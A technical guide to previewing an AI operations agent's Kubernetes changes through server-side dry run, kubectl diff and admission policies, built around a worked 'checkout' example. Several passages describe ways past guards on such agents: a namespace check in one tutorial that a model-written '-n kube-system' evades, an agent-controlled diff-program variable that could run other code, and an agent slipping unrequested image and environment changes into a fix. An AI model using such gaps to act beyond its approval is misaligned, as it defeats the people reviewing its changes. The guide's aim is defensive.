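# Previewing an AI agent's Kubernetes changes with server-side dry-run, kubectl diff and policy checks

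## How a change reaches a Kubernetes cluster and where it can be previewed

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. Engineers change a cluster by writing configuration files or typing commands, and some now hand part of that work to AI agents, which read the cluster's state, diagnose problems and propose fixes. Three checks can show the effect of a proposed change before anyone applies it. A server-side dry run sends the change to the cluster, which processes it fully but doesn't save the result. The command `kubectl diff` compares the cluster's current state with the result of such a dry run. Policy evaluation tests the change against rules that the cluster's operators have written. How much each check can reveal depends on how much of the change's route into the cluster it covers.

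### Objects, manifests and controllers

Kubernetes describes a cluster through stored records called objects. A Pod object describes one running copy of an application. A Deployment object specifies which container image (the packaged program) the application runs, with what settings, and in how many copies, or replicas. A Namespace object defines a compartment for other objects, such as all of one team's Deployments. The Kubernetes documentation calls each object a "record of intent" because once it exists, Kubernetes keeps working to make the cluster match it. Most objects therefore have a spec, where the author writes the desired state, and a status, where Kubernetes reports the actual state.

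Authors usually write the spec in a manifest, a text file in the YAML format. Here is the documentation's own example, cut down (a real Deployment also needs labels that tie it to its Pods):

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: nginx-deployment
spec:
  replicas: 2
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: nginx
        image: nginx:1.14.2
```

The file specifies two copies of the web server nginx at version 1.14.2. The command-line tool kubectl turns the file into an HTTP request and sends it to the API server, the component that receives every request to read or change the cluster. The Kubernetes list of components describes etcd as the key-value store for all API server data, and Polencic (2026) points out in *What happens inside the Kubernetes API server?* that only the API server communicates with it. Commands from engineers and agents, as well as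 the internal traffic of Kubernetes itself, all pass through the API server, so a rule applied there covers all of them.

Storing an object doesn't start anything by itself. Controllers are programs that watch the stored objects and act to bring the cluster into line with them. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature. Most controllers act by sending more requests to the API server, and other controllers then respond to the resulting changes.

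### The path of one write request

When an agent submits a new version of a Deployment, the API server first authenticates the sender, typically from a client certificate or a token. If authentication fails, the server rejects the request with HTTP status 401. A program such as an agent usually has its own identity, called a service account. If the agent uses an engineer's credentials instead, the API server identifies it as the engineer and records the engineer's name in the audit log.

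The API server next checks whether the sender is authorized to make the request, most often through role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted verbs on kinds of object, and binds it to users or service accounts. If no authorization module permits the request, the API server returns status 403. The check covers the sender, the action and the object affected, but not the content of the change. A role that lets an agent patch Deployments in one namespace therefore cannot allow it to raise a memory setting but forbid it to change the image.

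The API server then decodes the request into a structured object and fills in default values. It also detects misspelled fields at this stage. According to the Kubernetes API concepts documentation, kubectl requests strict validation by default, so the API server rejects a request that contains an unknown field. If the client doesn't specify a validation level, the API server drops the field, returns a warning and processes the rest of the request. An agent that calls the API directly instead of through kubectl can therefore get a success code even though the server dropped part of its change.

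Admission comes next, in two phases with a schema check between them. In the first phase, mutating admission, built-in plugins and webhooks (outside services that the API server calls) may change the object. iximiuz Labs' *Kubernetes*, a hands-on tutorial on admission control, demonstrates this with the LimitRanger plugin. The tutorial sets a default of half a processor core per container, then submits a Pod that specifies no processor share. The stored Pod has the default and an annotation recording that LimitRanger added it. The stored object can therefore differ from the submitted manifest, and reading the manifest alone will not reveal the difference.

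Schema validation checks that the altered object is still well formed, for example that a Pod has at least one container. Validating admission follows, using plugins, webhooks and policies that have access to the object's content. They can accept or reject the object or attach a warning, but they can't change it. A single rejection ends the request, whereas authorization needs only one approval to let a request through.

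The Kubernetes overview of access control gives a coarser order, with validation after all admission controllers. The iximiuz tutorial includes a test that distinguishes the two orders, using a Pod that breaks the CPU limit and also lacks an image. If validating admission ran first, the error would be about the limit, but the tutorial reports that the schema check catches the missing image first. A schema error in a preview can therefore hide a policy violation that the API server has not reached yet, so whoever corrects the error has to run the check again.

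If no check has rejected the object, the API server writes it to etcd and reports success, which means only that the record exists. The iximiuz lab, for example, has an API server and etcd but no controllers, so Deployments pass every stage but never turn into Pods. In a complete cluster, controllers act on the new record. The Deployment controller arranges for Pods to be created, the scheduler assigns each Pod to a machine, and the kubelet, an agent program on that machine, starts the containers.

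Read-only requests skip admission. Delete requests go through it, but they contain no new version of the object to validate, and any cascading deletion of dependent objects happens after the API server has accepted the request.

Each ordinary write also applies to a single object. When kubectl processes a directory of files, it sends separate requests, and the API has no transaction to group them. If an agent proposes six changes as one plan and the fourth fails, the first three remain in place.

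### What an operations agent is and what it proposes

An operations agent is a language model that runs in a loop and has tools for acting on a cluster. KodeKloud's *Building AI Agents That Manage Kubernetes*, a tutorial from a training company, builds one in about ninety lines of Python. The model is given a goal, generates a kubectl command and uses the output to choose the next step, for at most eight rounds. In the tutorial's example run, the agent inspects a Deployment with one replica, proposes `kubectl scale deploy/web -n shop --replicas=3`, waits for a person to approve it, and then checks that three replicas are running. KodeKloud distinguishes this kind of agent from a diagnostic tool, which reads and explains but changes nothing.

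In practice the products overlap. Billey (2026), in *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, broke a test cluster in five ways. In one case, a Pod tried to use 250 megabytes of memory under a limit of about 20, and the operating system killed it. He then tried three open-source tools. k8sgpt runs fixed analyses and can use a language model to explain the findings, kubectl-ai lets the model explore the cluster for itself, and kagent runs agents inside the cluster as Kubernetes objects. All three diagnosed faults, and one repaired the cluster on its own. This was one engineer's trial on a demonstration application, so it shows that such repairs happen but does not measure how often they are right.

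An agent can put its proposal in several forms:

- A manifest to apply. The agent supplies a file with the fields it wants, and kubectl works out whether to create or patch each object.
- A patch. The agent sends only the difference. The text is short, but its meaning depends on the object it lands on.
- An imperative command, such as the scale command above. It names one operation, and the reader can often grasp the direct change from the line itself.
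- A delete command. It names an object and contains no description of what that object holds.
- A pull request. The agent edits files in a Git repository and sends nothing to the cluster. Under GitOps, a controller applies the files after someone merges them, with the controller's identity and not the agent's.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, imperative commands bypass change review and leave no audit trail of the change, while changes made through files in Git can have both. The documentation also warns against managing one object with more than one technique. An agent does this when it patches a live Deployment that a team otherwise maintains through files, and a later replacement from the file can erase the agent's fix.

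### How far each check follows the request

A dry run goes through every stage before storage. `kubectl diff` covers the same stages because it compares the live object with the proposed version returned by a dry run. Policy evaluation alone covers much less, because it only applies written rules to the object's content, as validating admission does. During a dry run, the API server also evaluates the rules installed in the cluster. Separate tools can apply rules to a manifest before anyone contacts the cluster.

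| Stage | What happens there | Dry run | `kubectl diff` | Policy evaluation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Establishes who is asking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorization | Checks the sender's permissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decoding | Parses fields and fills in defaults | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutating admission | May alter the object | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schema validation | Checks that the object is well formed | Yes | Yes | No |
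| Validating admission | Applies rules to the content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage | Writes the object to etcd | No | No | No |
| Controller action | Starts, stops or removes things | No | No | No |

As the last two rows show, all three checks can predict the record that Kubernetes would store, but not what controllers do once that record exists. For some changes, those controller actions would cause most of the damage.

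### Preview and enforcement

A dry run or a diff shows what a change would do, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending the real request regardless of the result, or from skipping the preview. An RBAC rule or an admission policy that denies requests applies to the real request, whether or not anyone previewed it. For example, the built-in NamespaceLifecycle plugin prevents the deletion of three system namespaces, `default`, `kube-system` and `kube-public`, according to the Kubernetes page on admission control. It does so for agents and administrators alike, but it doesn't give the same protection to namespaces that a team has created.

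The same policy can provide information by rejecting an object during a dry run and stop a change by rejecting the real request. Enforcing policies does not replace previewing changes, because a request can satisfy every rule in the cluster and still do something nobody wanted.

An agent's credentials determine what it can modify, regardless of the instructions in its prompt. When Billey asked kubectl-ai for a diagnosis, he told it not to modify anything. The model may well comply, but the instruction can't block a change. Checks in the agent's own code are more reliable but can still be bypassed. KodeKloud's script refuses any verb outside a short list, and KodeKloud presents it as confining the agent to the namespace `shop`. However, the code adds that namespace only if the command does not already name one, so a command that the model writes with `-n kube-system` is left unchanged. A read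 would run immediately, and a write would be stopped only if the person at the approval prompt noticed the two extra words. For production, KodeKloud advises moving these controls into RBAC and admission policies, which the API server applies however the command was written.

### One agent, two changes

Suppose a team runs an online shop on Kubernetes. A Deployment named `checkout` handles payments with 6 replicas, and its containers keep crashing because they run out of memory. An engineer asks an operations agent to stop the crashes and tidy up at the same time. The agent inspects the cluster and proposes two changes.

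(a) The agent proposes to edit the Deployment `checkout`. The new manifest raises the memory request from 1Gi to 3Gi (a Gi, or gibibyte, is slightly more than a gigabyte). Kubernetes reserves this amount of memory for a container when it picks a machine. The manifest also changes the image tag, which selects the program's version, and drops an environment variable, a named setting the program reads when it starts.

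(b) It wants to delete the namespace `shop-old`.

As commands, the proposal is two lines long:

```
kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml
kubectl delete namespace shop-old
```

They reach the API server as separate requests, a patch and a delete, and it can accept one while refusing the other.

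## Running a server-side dry run

To preview the new `checkout` manifest, an engineer or the agent's own tooling adds one flag to the apply command:

```
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f checkout.yaml
```

kubectl prints a line such as `deployment.apps/checkout configured (server dry run)`, and the six running copies of `checkout` carry on as before. With `-o yaml` added, kubectl prints the whole object that the API server would have stored. A reviewer needs that output, because the short line reveals only that the API server accepted the request.

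### Client and server dry runs

The flag also accepts the value `client`. kubectl then builds the object itself and prints it without submitting the change. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff*, the blog post that announced the beta release of server-side dry run in version 1.13, explains why this wasn't enough: a local dry run gets no validation from the server and never reaches the validating admission controllers. It also can't show default values, edits by webhooks or the result of merging a patch into the live object. Several kinds of error come to light only with `--dry-run=server`:

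- a policy, webhook or quota that rejects the object
- an invalid name for a custom resource (an object of a kind that someone has added to Kubernetes), which only the server validates
- a create request for an object that already exists
- a namespace that doesn't exist
- a missing permission to make the change, since the API server authorizes a dry run exactly as it would the real request

A client dry run may also try to contact the server. The GitHub issue *kubectl apply --dry-run=client attempts to connect to the server* describes this behavior, so a build pipeline without access to the cluster can't rely on a client dry run.

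A language model trained on old tutorials may produce either of two older forms of the dry-run flag. *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal for dry run, kept a bare `--dry-run` as a synonym for `--dry-run=client` during a deprecation period. The beta release used `--server-dry-run`, which Kubernetes deprecated in version 1.18. The gate should therefore set the flag in its own code rather than rely on the model to supply it.

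kubectl's tests, in a copy of the source code hosted by NetApp, check that a command returns an error if it combines `--dry-run=server` with `--force`, an option that lets kubectl delete and recreate an object it can't patch. If an agent proposes a forced apply, nobody can preview it in that form, which is a good reason to refuse it.

### What the API server does with `dryRun=All`

kubectl translates the flag into a query parameter on the HTTP request. If `checkout` is in a namespace called `shop`, the preview looks like this:

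```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout?dryRun=All
```

The API server merges the patch into the live Deployment and takes the result through the same stages as a real request, but at the last stage the storage layer reports success without writing anything. The API server then returns the finished object with the normal status code, so a program that checks only the status code can't tell a dry run from a real change.

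The parameter works on all four HTTP methods that modify objects, and the method determines what a preview can test.

| Method | Real effect | What the dry run tests, besides admission and validation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST | Creates an object | Whether the name is free | The complete new object, or an `AlreadyExists` error |
| PUT | Replaces an object | Whether the object exists and is unchanged since the client read it | The complete replacement, or a `NotFound` or conflict error |
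| PATCH | Changes part of an object | Whether the patch merges with the live object | The merged object, or an error |
| DELETE | Removes an object | Whether the API server would accept the deletion | Acceptance or an error, with no list of what else would disappear |

A program that calls the API without kubectl will perform a real write if it sends `?dryRun` instead of `?dryRun=All`. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, the parameter accepts either `All` or no value, and no value means that side effects are allowed. Red Hat's *Project APIs*, a reference for its Kubernetes distribution OpenShift, specifies an error response for any value the server doesn't recognize, so an agent that sends `dryRun=true` should get an error instead of changing the cluster.

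### Which values may differ in the real request

The returned object comes close to what a real request would store, but some of its values belong to the preview alone. Kubernetes lists these:

- the name, if the manifest asks for a generated one through `generateName`
- the creation and deletion timestamps
- the UID, a random identifier for the object
- the resourceVersion, which changes with every stored version
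- any field that a mutating admission controller sets
- the IP addresses and ports that the API server assigns to a Service, the object that gives an application a stable network address

The first four need little review. Fields set by mutating admission matter more, because a webhook can add a container or change an image. The API server calls the webhook again for the real request, and the webhook's configuration or code may have changed by then. For Services, it is best not to copy an address from a preview into another manifest.

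Dry run has at least one known defect beyond this list. Red Hat records an unresolved bug, also present in plain Kubernetes, that affects teams switching from ordinary apply to server-side apply, in which the API server does the merging instead of kubectl. When they preview the switch, the output still contains fields that the real command removes.

The API server also doesn't look outside the cluster to complete a preview. Knative is a system for running web services on Kubernetes, and its documentation page *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* says that a dry run doesn't resolve image references or start Pods. The agent's change to `checkout` includes a new image tag. The dry run succeeds even if no image with that tag exists, because the API server treats the tag as just text in a valid field.

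### Webhooks that refuse a dry run

A server-side dry run can still change something through an admission webhook, because the API server has no control over what the webhook does with a request. Most webhooks only read the object and return a decision or a patch, but some also make changes elsewhere. For example, a webhook might add every new Service to a company's address register. During a dry run, it would add a Service that is never created. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls changes made outside the object side effects and requires a separate process to correct them afterwards, since a later stage may still reject the object.

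The `sideEffects` field in a webhook's configuration declares whether calling the webhook has side effects. `None` means that it never does, and `NoneOnDryRun` means that it may, but that the webhook suppresses them during a dry run. To know when to suppress them, the webhook's code has to read the `dryRun` field in the message that the API server sends it. If a webhook that applies to the request declares neither value, the API server doesn't call it and fails the whole dry run.

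KEP-576 proposed a simpler true-or-false field called `dryRunnable`, but Kubernetes shipped `sideEffects` instead. A cluster operator who follows the proposal will look for a setting that doesn't exist.

In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a thread on the forum of the software company Elastic, a user reports that the API server rejected dry runs as bad requests. ECK is Elastic's operator, a set of controllers and webhooks that runs the search engine Elasticsearch on Kubernetes. According to the error message, Elastic's validation webhook for Elasticsearch didn't support dry runs. The configuration listed nine webhooks, all with side effects marked as `Unknown`. The reply attributed this to the installation method. Elastic's installation package for the tool Helm sets the side-effects field correctly where the Kubernetes version supports it. The single-file installer omits the field because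 the file also has to work on Kubernetes versions without it, so its users have to add the value by hand.

An upgrade can cause the same failure without anyone changing the agent. Red Hat tracked a September 2020 case in which a pre-release build of OpenShift 4.6 on Amazon's cloud rejected dry runs for new Pods. The cause was a webhook that gives Pods an Amazon identity and didn't support dry run. It had lacked that support in OpenShift 4.5 too, but that version didn't register the webhook. A build from three days later contained the fix.

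In both cases the error carried no information about the proposed object, and the real request might well have succeeded. A gate should report such an error as "no preview available" and name the webhook. If it reports the error to the agent as a fault in the manifest, the agent may start editing a correct file, though sending the real request without a preview would be worse.

A dry run can also skip a webhook without reporting an error. If the webhook doesn't respond in time (ten seconds by default), the API server applies the webhook's failure policy. The default policy, `Fail`, rejects the request. `Ignore` lets the request continue without the webhook's check, so a dry run can pass during a brief outage and the webhook can reject the real request a minute later.

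### Whether a dry run really changes nothing

The Kubernetes documentation guarantees that a dry run stores nothing and has no other side effects. The API server's own code implements this for built-in kinds of object, but the guarantee also depends on other software. Webhooks declare whether they have side effects, and the API server can't verify those declarations. The API server also forwards requests for some kinds of object to extension API servers, which are separate programs with their own storage code and must honor the dry-run flag themselves. The client also has to send the flag. OpenShift has had failures in which an extension API server didn't honor the flag and others in which the client didn't send it.

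The best-known case concerns `oc diff`, OpenShift's version of `kubectl diff`, which relies on a dry run. Washer (2020), in *'oc diff' Applies Changes to the Cluster*, compared a file describing a new Project (OpenShift's form of a namespace) with a cluster that had no such Project. The command printed the expected comparison but also created the Project. Washer found the fault on versions 4.2.18, 4.3.21 and 4.4.3. Red Hat's engineers first suspected the command-line tool, so Washer tested different client and cluster versions together. A 4.5 client still created the Project on a 4.2 cluster, while a 4.3 client behaved correctly on a 4.5 cluster, which showed that the fault was in the server. Red Hat closed the report in September 2020 with an update to version 4.5.

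Red Hat's *Running 'oc diff' Creates a Change in the Cluster* confirms the problem for OpenShift 4.2 to 4.4, but only subscribers can read its explanation, and the bug record closes without one, so the root cause is not public. In Washer's logs, the preview from the faulty cluster included a resourceVersion, and the preview's UID matched that of the Project he then found in the cluster. On the repaired versions, the preview had no resourceVersion, as KEP-576 had specified for objects that don't exist yet. A resourceVersion in the preview of a new object is therefore a sign that something has stored the object.

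Red Hat did publish the cause of a later failure. Red Hat's *'oc delete istag/$ISTAG --dry-run=server' is unexpectedly deleting the object from the server* contains a terminal log from OpenShift 4.15. The reporter deleted an image stream tag, OpenShift's pointer to a container image, with `--dry-run=client`, and the tag survived. With `--dry-run=server`, the tool printed `deleted (server dry run)`, but the tag was gone. A Secret, a built-in kind of object, survived the same test. A follow-up report, Red Hat's *'oc create istag/$ISTAG --dry-run=server' is unexpectedly creating the object from the server*, showed that creation had the same fault and explained that OpenShift's API servers for images had never connected the dry-run option to their storage layer, so they executed the requests. Projects also come from an OpenShift API server, and a similar omission would explain Washer's case,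 though nothing published confirms it.

In OpenShift 4.9, a client fault caused permanent changes to configmaps and secrets during server-side dry runs. Szulik, in *oc set data --dry-run=server makes persistent changes to configmaps and secrets*, attributed the changes to several `oc set` subcommands that did not use the flag properly. The output reproduced in Red Hat's *[RHOCP 4.x] The option "--dry-run=server" makes permanent changes to secrets and configmaps* still ends with `(server dry run)`. The client prints that text, so it does not confirm what the server did.

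These bug reports come from one distribution and don't show how common such faults are, but they do indicate which components to check. `checkout` is a Deployment and `shop-old` is a Namespace, both built-in kinds, and plain kubectl sends the requests, so neither preview depends on the components that failed. There is less reason to trust previews from an agent with access to kinds served by extension API servers.

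Before relying on the gate, a team can use a test cluster to check that a dry run saves no changes. For every kind of object the agent may change, they preview creating one with a throwaway name, then try to read it, which should fail. For updates, they compare the object's resourceVersion before and after the preview, and the two should match. For deletions, they preview deleting a disposable object and confirm that it still exists. It makes sense to repeat these tests after each cluster upgrade.

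### Files whose objects depend on each other

A dry run checks each request against what the cluster has stored at that moment. For a proposal with several objects, this creates a problem, because previewing the first object doesn't make it available to the second. Suppose the agent had written a file `staging.yaml` that creates a namespace `shop-staging` and a Deployment inside it. The preview would fail:

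```
namespace/shop-staging created (server dry run)
Error from server (NotFound): error when creating "staging.yaml":
namespaces "shop-staging" not found
```

Without the dry-run flag, the same file works, because the namespace has been stored by the time the API server receives the Deployment. Developers of StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, ran into this error whenever they uploaded an application with its own namespace. Bastos (2024), in *Improvement log error indicating namespace not found*, called the message expected and harmless and suppressed it in the log. Suppressing it was reasonable for an installer that always creates the namespace itself, but a gate for an agent shouldn't do the same, because a misspelled namespace produces the same message. The gate has to check whether the same proposal creates the missing namespace.

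The same thing happens with new kinds of object. A CustomResourceDefinition (CRD) is an object that adds a kind to the Kubernetes API, and custom resources are objects of that kind. Until the CRD is in storage, the API server has no schema for them and rejects them in a preview. This failure can also block the real change. Argo CD, a widely used GitOps controller, runs a dry run on every object before it applies any. 75asu's *ArgoCD Validates Everything Before Syncing Anything* (2026) describes a deployment in which one of the objects needed a CRD that another component would install. The dry run failed because the CRD was missing, so Argo CD stopped before installing that component. Dividing the objects into ordered waves had not prevented this, because waves only control the order in which Argo CD applies objects after the dry run.

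According to an older edition of Argo CD's *Sync Options*, Argo CD automatically skips the dry run for a custom resource if the CRD's manifest is part of the same operation. For CRDs installed another way, the setting `SkipDryRunOnMissingResource=true` skips the dry run only while the CRD is missing from the cluster. However, 75asu lists this setting among the remedies that don't work for the blocked deployment.

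Someone building a gate has a few ways around the problem, and each costs something.

- Split the proposal. A person approves the namespace or the CRD, the gate applies it for real, and the dry run of the remaining objects follows. This gives a full preview of everything else, at the price of two approvals and a partly finished change if the second one fails. An empty namespace does little harm, but a CRD affects the whole cluster.
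- Apply everything to a disposable cluster first. This tests the whole batch in order, but the result is only as good as the copy, which needs the same policies, webhooks and Kubernetes version.
- Let the dependent objects through without a preview and mark them as unchecked. This is quick, and acceptable if the reviewer can see which objects the API server never evaluated.

The agent's actual proposal doesn't have this difficulty, because `checkout` already exists and deleting `shop-old` doesn't depend on the first command. But the API server previews the `checkout` change in a cluster where `shop-old` still exists. If `checkout` used anything in that namespace, the dry run wouldn't show that dependency.

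### How a dry run treats quota

A ResourceQuota caps what a namespace may use, such as the total memory its Pods request. The admission plugin that enforces it normally has a side effect, because it deducts each request it admits from the remaining quota. KEP-576 names ResourceQuota among the built-in plugins that might need changes for this reason, and Kubernetes now states that all built-in plugins support dry run. Knative lists quotas among the things a server-side dry run checks. A preview can therefore fail on an exhausted quota, but it must not use up any of the quota itself.

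Several previews can each pass even when the changes can't all be applied together. If a namespace has 4Gi of memory left and an agent proposes two Pods that request 3Gi each, both dry runs succeed because each starts with the same 4Gi. In the real run, the API server accepts the first Pod and rejects the second.

A dry run misses more with Deployments, because a memory quota applies to Pods and previewing a Deployment creates none. The agent proposes raising the memory request of `checkout` from 1Gi to 3Gi, which would raise the total for its 6 replicas from 6Gi to 18Gi. If the namespace had a quota of 10Gi, the dry run would still accept the new manifest, and the shortage would appear only when the controllers tried to create the new Pods. A reviewer has to check the new total separately against the limit and current use shown by `kubectl describe resourcequota -n shop`. The gate can also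 build a single Pod from the Deployment's template and dry-run that. The API server then checks that Pod against the quota and the rules for Pods, but doesn't check whether all six would fit.

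## Producing and reading a kubectl diff

A server-side dry run of the `checkout` change returns the whole Deployment, and a reviewer would have to search it for the differences. `kubectl diff` prints only the differences, with a few unchanged lines around each:

```
kubectl diff -f checkout.yaml
```

Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020), the enhancement proposal for `kubectl diff`, lists four versions of an object that a tool could compare: the file, the last-applied file, the live object, and the future object that applying the file would produce. After trying several combinations in an early release, the developers chose to compare the live object with the future one because that comparison shows what will change in the cluster. A Git diff compares two versions of the file, so if someone has edited the live Deployment by hand, it won't show that applying the file would undo the edit.

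### How kubectl builds the comparison

KEP-491 describes five steps:

1. kubectl fetches the live object.
2. It prepares an apply request with the dry-run flag, which will return the future object.
3. It inserts the live object's resourceVersion into the patch, so that the API server refuses the request if the object has changed since kubectl read it.
4. It writes the two versions to temporary files.
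5. It runs the program `diff` on the files, or another program named in the environment variable `KUBECTL_EXTERNAL_DIFF`.

The resourceVersion keeps changes the agent didn't propose out of the result. Suppose an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of replicas to the load, raises `checkout` from 6 to 8 replicas between the read and the dry run. The API server returns a conflict, and kubectl starts again from the first step. Without the resourceVersion, the output would show the increase as if the agent had proposed it.

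In version 1.28, the source code of `kubectl diff` (Kubernetes, 2017) allows four attempts. On the fourth, kubectl leaves out the resourceVersion and logs a warning that the object "keeps changing, diffing without lock". A gate should check for that warning and repeat the preview later. With `--server-side`, kubectl never adds the resourceVersion, so an unrelated change can appear in the output on the first attempt without a warning.

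If the object doesn't exist yet, kubectl previews its creation and marks every line as new. If the preview of any object in a directory fails, kubectl prints no diff for the others either. A gate that previews one file at a time can still show the diffs for the other files when one manifest is bad.

### Exit codes

Scripts learn the outcome from the exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes. Kubernetes' *kubectl diff*, the command's reference page, defines three outcomes:

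| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No differences |
| 1 | Differences found |
| Above 1 | kubectl or the diff program failed |

Most commands return 1 for a failure, and many build systems stop at any code other than 0. A pipeline that treats `kubectl diff` this way breaks whenever there is something to review. A common repair is to append `|| true`, which hides real errors as well. An expired credential or a rejected manifest then produces an empty file, and the gate reports that nothing will change. This version keeps the outcomes apart:

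```bash
status=0
kubectl diff -f checkout.yaml > checkout.diff || status=$?
case "$status" in
  0) echo "no change" ;;
  1) echo "changes to review" ;;
  *) echo "preview failed" >&2; exit "$status" ;;
esac
```

Piping the output into another program can also lose the exit code, because the shell normally reports the status of the last program in the pipe. kubectl expects an external diff program to follow the same exit code convention, so a viewer that always returns 0 would signal no changes even when there are some. The gate should set `KUBECTL_EXTERNAL_DIFF` itself, because kubectl runs the program named in that variable, and an agent that controls it could run something else with the gate's access.

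### The `checkout` diff line by line

For the agent's edit, the output might look like this, with the temporary paths and one long line of JSON cut short:

```diff
--- LIVE/apps.v1.Deployment.shop.checkout
+++ MERGED/apps.v1.Deployment.shop.checkout
@@ -3,10 +3,11 @@
 metadata:
   annotations:
     deployment.kubernetes.io/revision: "12"
+    example.com/cost-center: payments
     kubectl.kubernetes.io/last-applied-configuration: |
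       {"apiVersion":"apps/v1","kind":"Deployment", ...}
   creationTimestamp: "2026-02-03T10:12:45Z"
-  generation: 14
+  generation: 15
   labels:
     app: checkout
   name: checkout
@@ -34,14 +35,12 @@
       - env:
         - name: LOG_LEVEL
           value: info
-        - name: PAYMENT_TIMEOUT
-          value: 30s
-        image: registry.example.com/checkout:2.4.1
+        image: registry.example.com/checkout:2.5.0
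         imagePullPolicy: IfNotPresent
         name: checkout
         resources:
           requests:
-            memory: 1Gi
+            memory: 3Gi
         terminationMessagePath: /dev/termination-log
         terminationMessagePolicy: File
       dnsPolicy: ClusterFirst
```

The output of kubectl diff is in unified diff format. A minus sign marks a line that only the live object has, and a plus sign marks a line that only the object after the change would have. Lines with neither sign are unchanged context. A changed value appears as a minus line followed by a plus line.

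- The two lines at the top name the files. Each file name contains the API group and version, the kind, the namespace and the object's name, so the reviewer can confirm that this is the Deployment `checkout` in `shop`.
- `@@ -3,10 +3,11 @@` gives the position of the block: ten lines of the live file and eleven of the future file, both starting at line 3.
- The `cost-center` annotation is the field that a mutating webhook adds. The agent's manifest doesn't contain it. In this example, the operators installed the webhook after the last write to `checkout`, so the live object doesn't have the annotation yet.
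- `generation` is a counter that the API server raises when the spec changes. It needs no review.
- The two `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` lines have no plus lines to replace them, so the environment variable disappears. The diff can't show how the program behaves without it.
- The `image` lines change the program's version from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0. The engineer asked for an end to the crashes, and the agent should explain why that needs a new version.
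- The `memory` lines are the actual fix. The block sets no memory limit, so a container could already use more than 1Gi, but only if its machine had memory to spare.

Storing this object would also start a rollout, in which controllers replace the running Pods, but the diff contains no line for that.

The output doesn't show where each line came from. A reviewer or a script can find the additions that the agent didn't write by checking each plus line against the manifest. These additions come from default values, webhooks or other edits made by the API server, and they are worth checking even when they seem harmless. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, describes a policy in the policy engine Kyverno that adds an annotation to every object in a cluster. Strimzi's controller removed the annotation, Kyverno added it again at the next update, and the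 two could continue in a loop. In a cluster like that, the same unexplained line can reappear in later previews.

Merging can also change the order of a list. The same block then appears with minus signs in one place and plus signs in another, although its content hasn't changed.

### Why apply removes some missing fields and keeps others

The agent's manifest omits `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` but doesn't explicitly delete it. Whether the omission removes the variable depends on the field's history, so a reader can't tell from the manifest alone.

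By default, kubectl uses client-side apply and computes the patch itself. Each time someone applies a file, kubectl stores a copy of it in the `last-applied-configuration` annotation, which is visible in the diff above. According to the Kubernetes guide to managing objects with configuration files, kubectl removes a live field that is in the annotation but missing from the new file, and leaves alone a live field that is in neither, on the assumption that someone else manages it.

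`PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` was in the file that the team last applied, so omitting it from the new manifest removes it from the Deployment. If an engineer had added the variable directly to the live Deployment, the annotation wouldn't contain it, so the same manifest would leave it in place and the diff would show no change to it. `kubectl create` and `kubectl replace` don't maintain the annotation, which is why the guide warns against mixing them with `kubectl apply`. Setting a field to `null` in the manifest removes it whatever the annotation contains.

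An AI agent can do damage by leaving lines out of a manifest. If the last applied file contained `replicas: 6` and the new one omits it, kubectl clears the field and the API server fills in the default of 1, so payments would run on a single copy. The diff shows this as a change from 6 to 1.

An old value in the manifest causes a similar problem. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026), a tutorial on both apply modes, describes a test in which a Deployment's file set 3 replicas and a direct patch raised the live number to 5. Applying the unchanged file again set the number back to 3, with no warning or error. An agent that starts from a file in Git instead of the live object can easily do the same. `kubectl diff` would show the change from 5 to 3, because it compares the live object with the result of applying the file.

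kubectl merges some lists and replaces others, depending on the field. It merges a Deployment's containers by name, so it removes a container that the previous file listed and the new file omits, but keeps one that another tool added. It replaces a container's whole list of arguments. If the live list is `a, b, d` and the new file has `a, c`, the result is `a, c`, so `d` is removed even if no applied file contained it.

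### Previewing in the same apply mode

With `--server-side`, the API server merges changes based on field ownership. It records in the object's `managedFields` which tool, called a field manager, set each field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, if a manager stops including a field it owns, the API server deletes the field or resets it to its default, unless another manager also owns it.

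LearnKube demonstrated this with two managers, `kubectl` and `helm`, that both owned `replicas: 3`. The value stayed at 3 after `kubectl` dropped the field, then fell to 1 after `helm` dropped it too.

| What the manifest does | Client-side apply | Server-side apply |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a field it used to set | Removes it or resets it to the default | Does the same, unless another manager also owns it |
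| Omits a field that only another tool set | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Changes a field that another manager owns | Overwrites it without warning | Returns a conflict error naming the field and the manager |

The option `--force-conflicts`, which works only with `--server-side`, overwrites the conflicting fields and transfers their ownership. A conflict in a preview is evidence that another tool depends on the field, and a gate that always adds the option hides that evidence. Conflict detection is also incomplete, as LearnKube found that a direct patch could change a field owned through server-side apply without causing a conflict.

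`--field-manager` sets the name under which the request claims fields. Without it, kubectl uses `kubectl` for server-side apply and `kubectl-client-side-apply` for client-side apply. If the agent normally applies `checkout` server-side as `ops-agent`, but the gate omits that name from the preview, the API server would report conflicts over the image and the memory request because `ops-agent` owns them. With `--force-conflicts`, the diff would show both changes but keep `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` because `ops-agent` still owns it, while the real command would remove it.

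The preview therefore has to use the same mode, manager name and conflict option as the real command:

```
kubectl diff  --server-side --field-manager=ops-agent -f checkout.yaml
kubectl apply --server-side --field-manager=ops-agent -f checkout.yaml
```

A gate can build both lines from one set of options, so that nobody has to keep them in step by hand.

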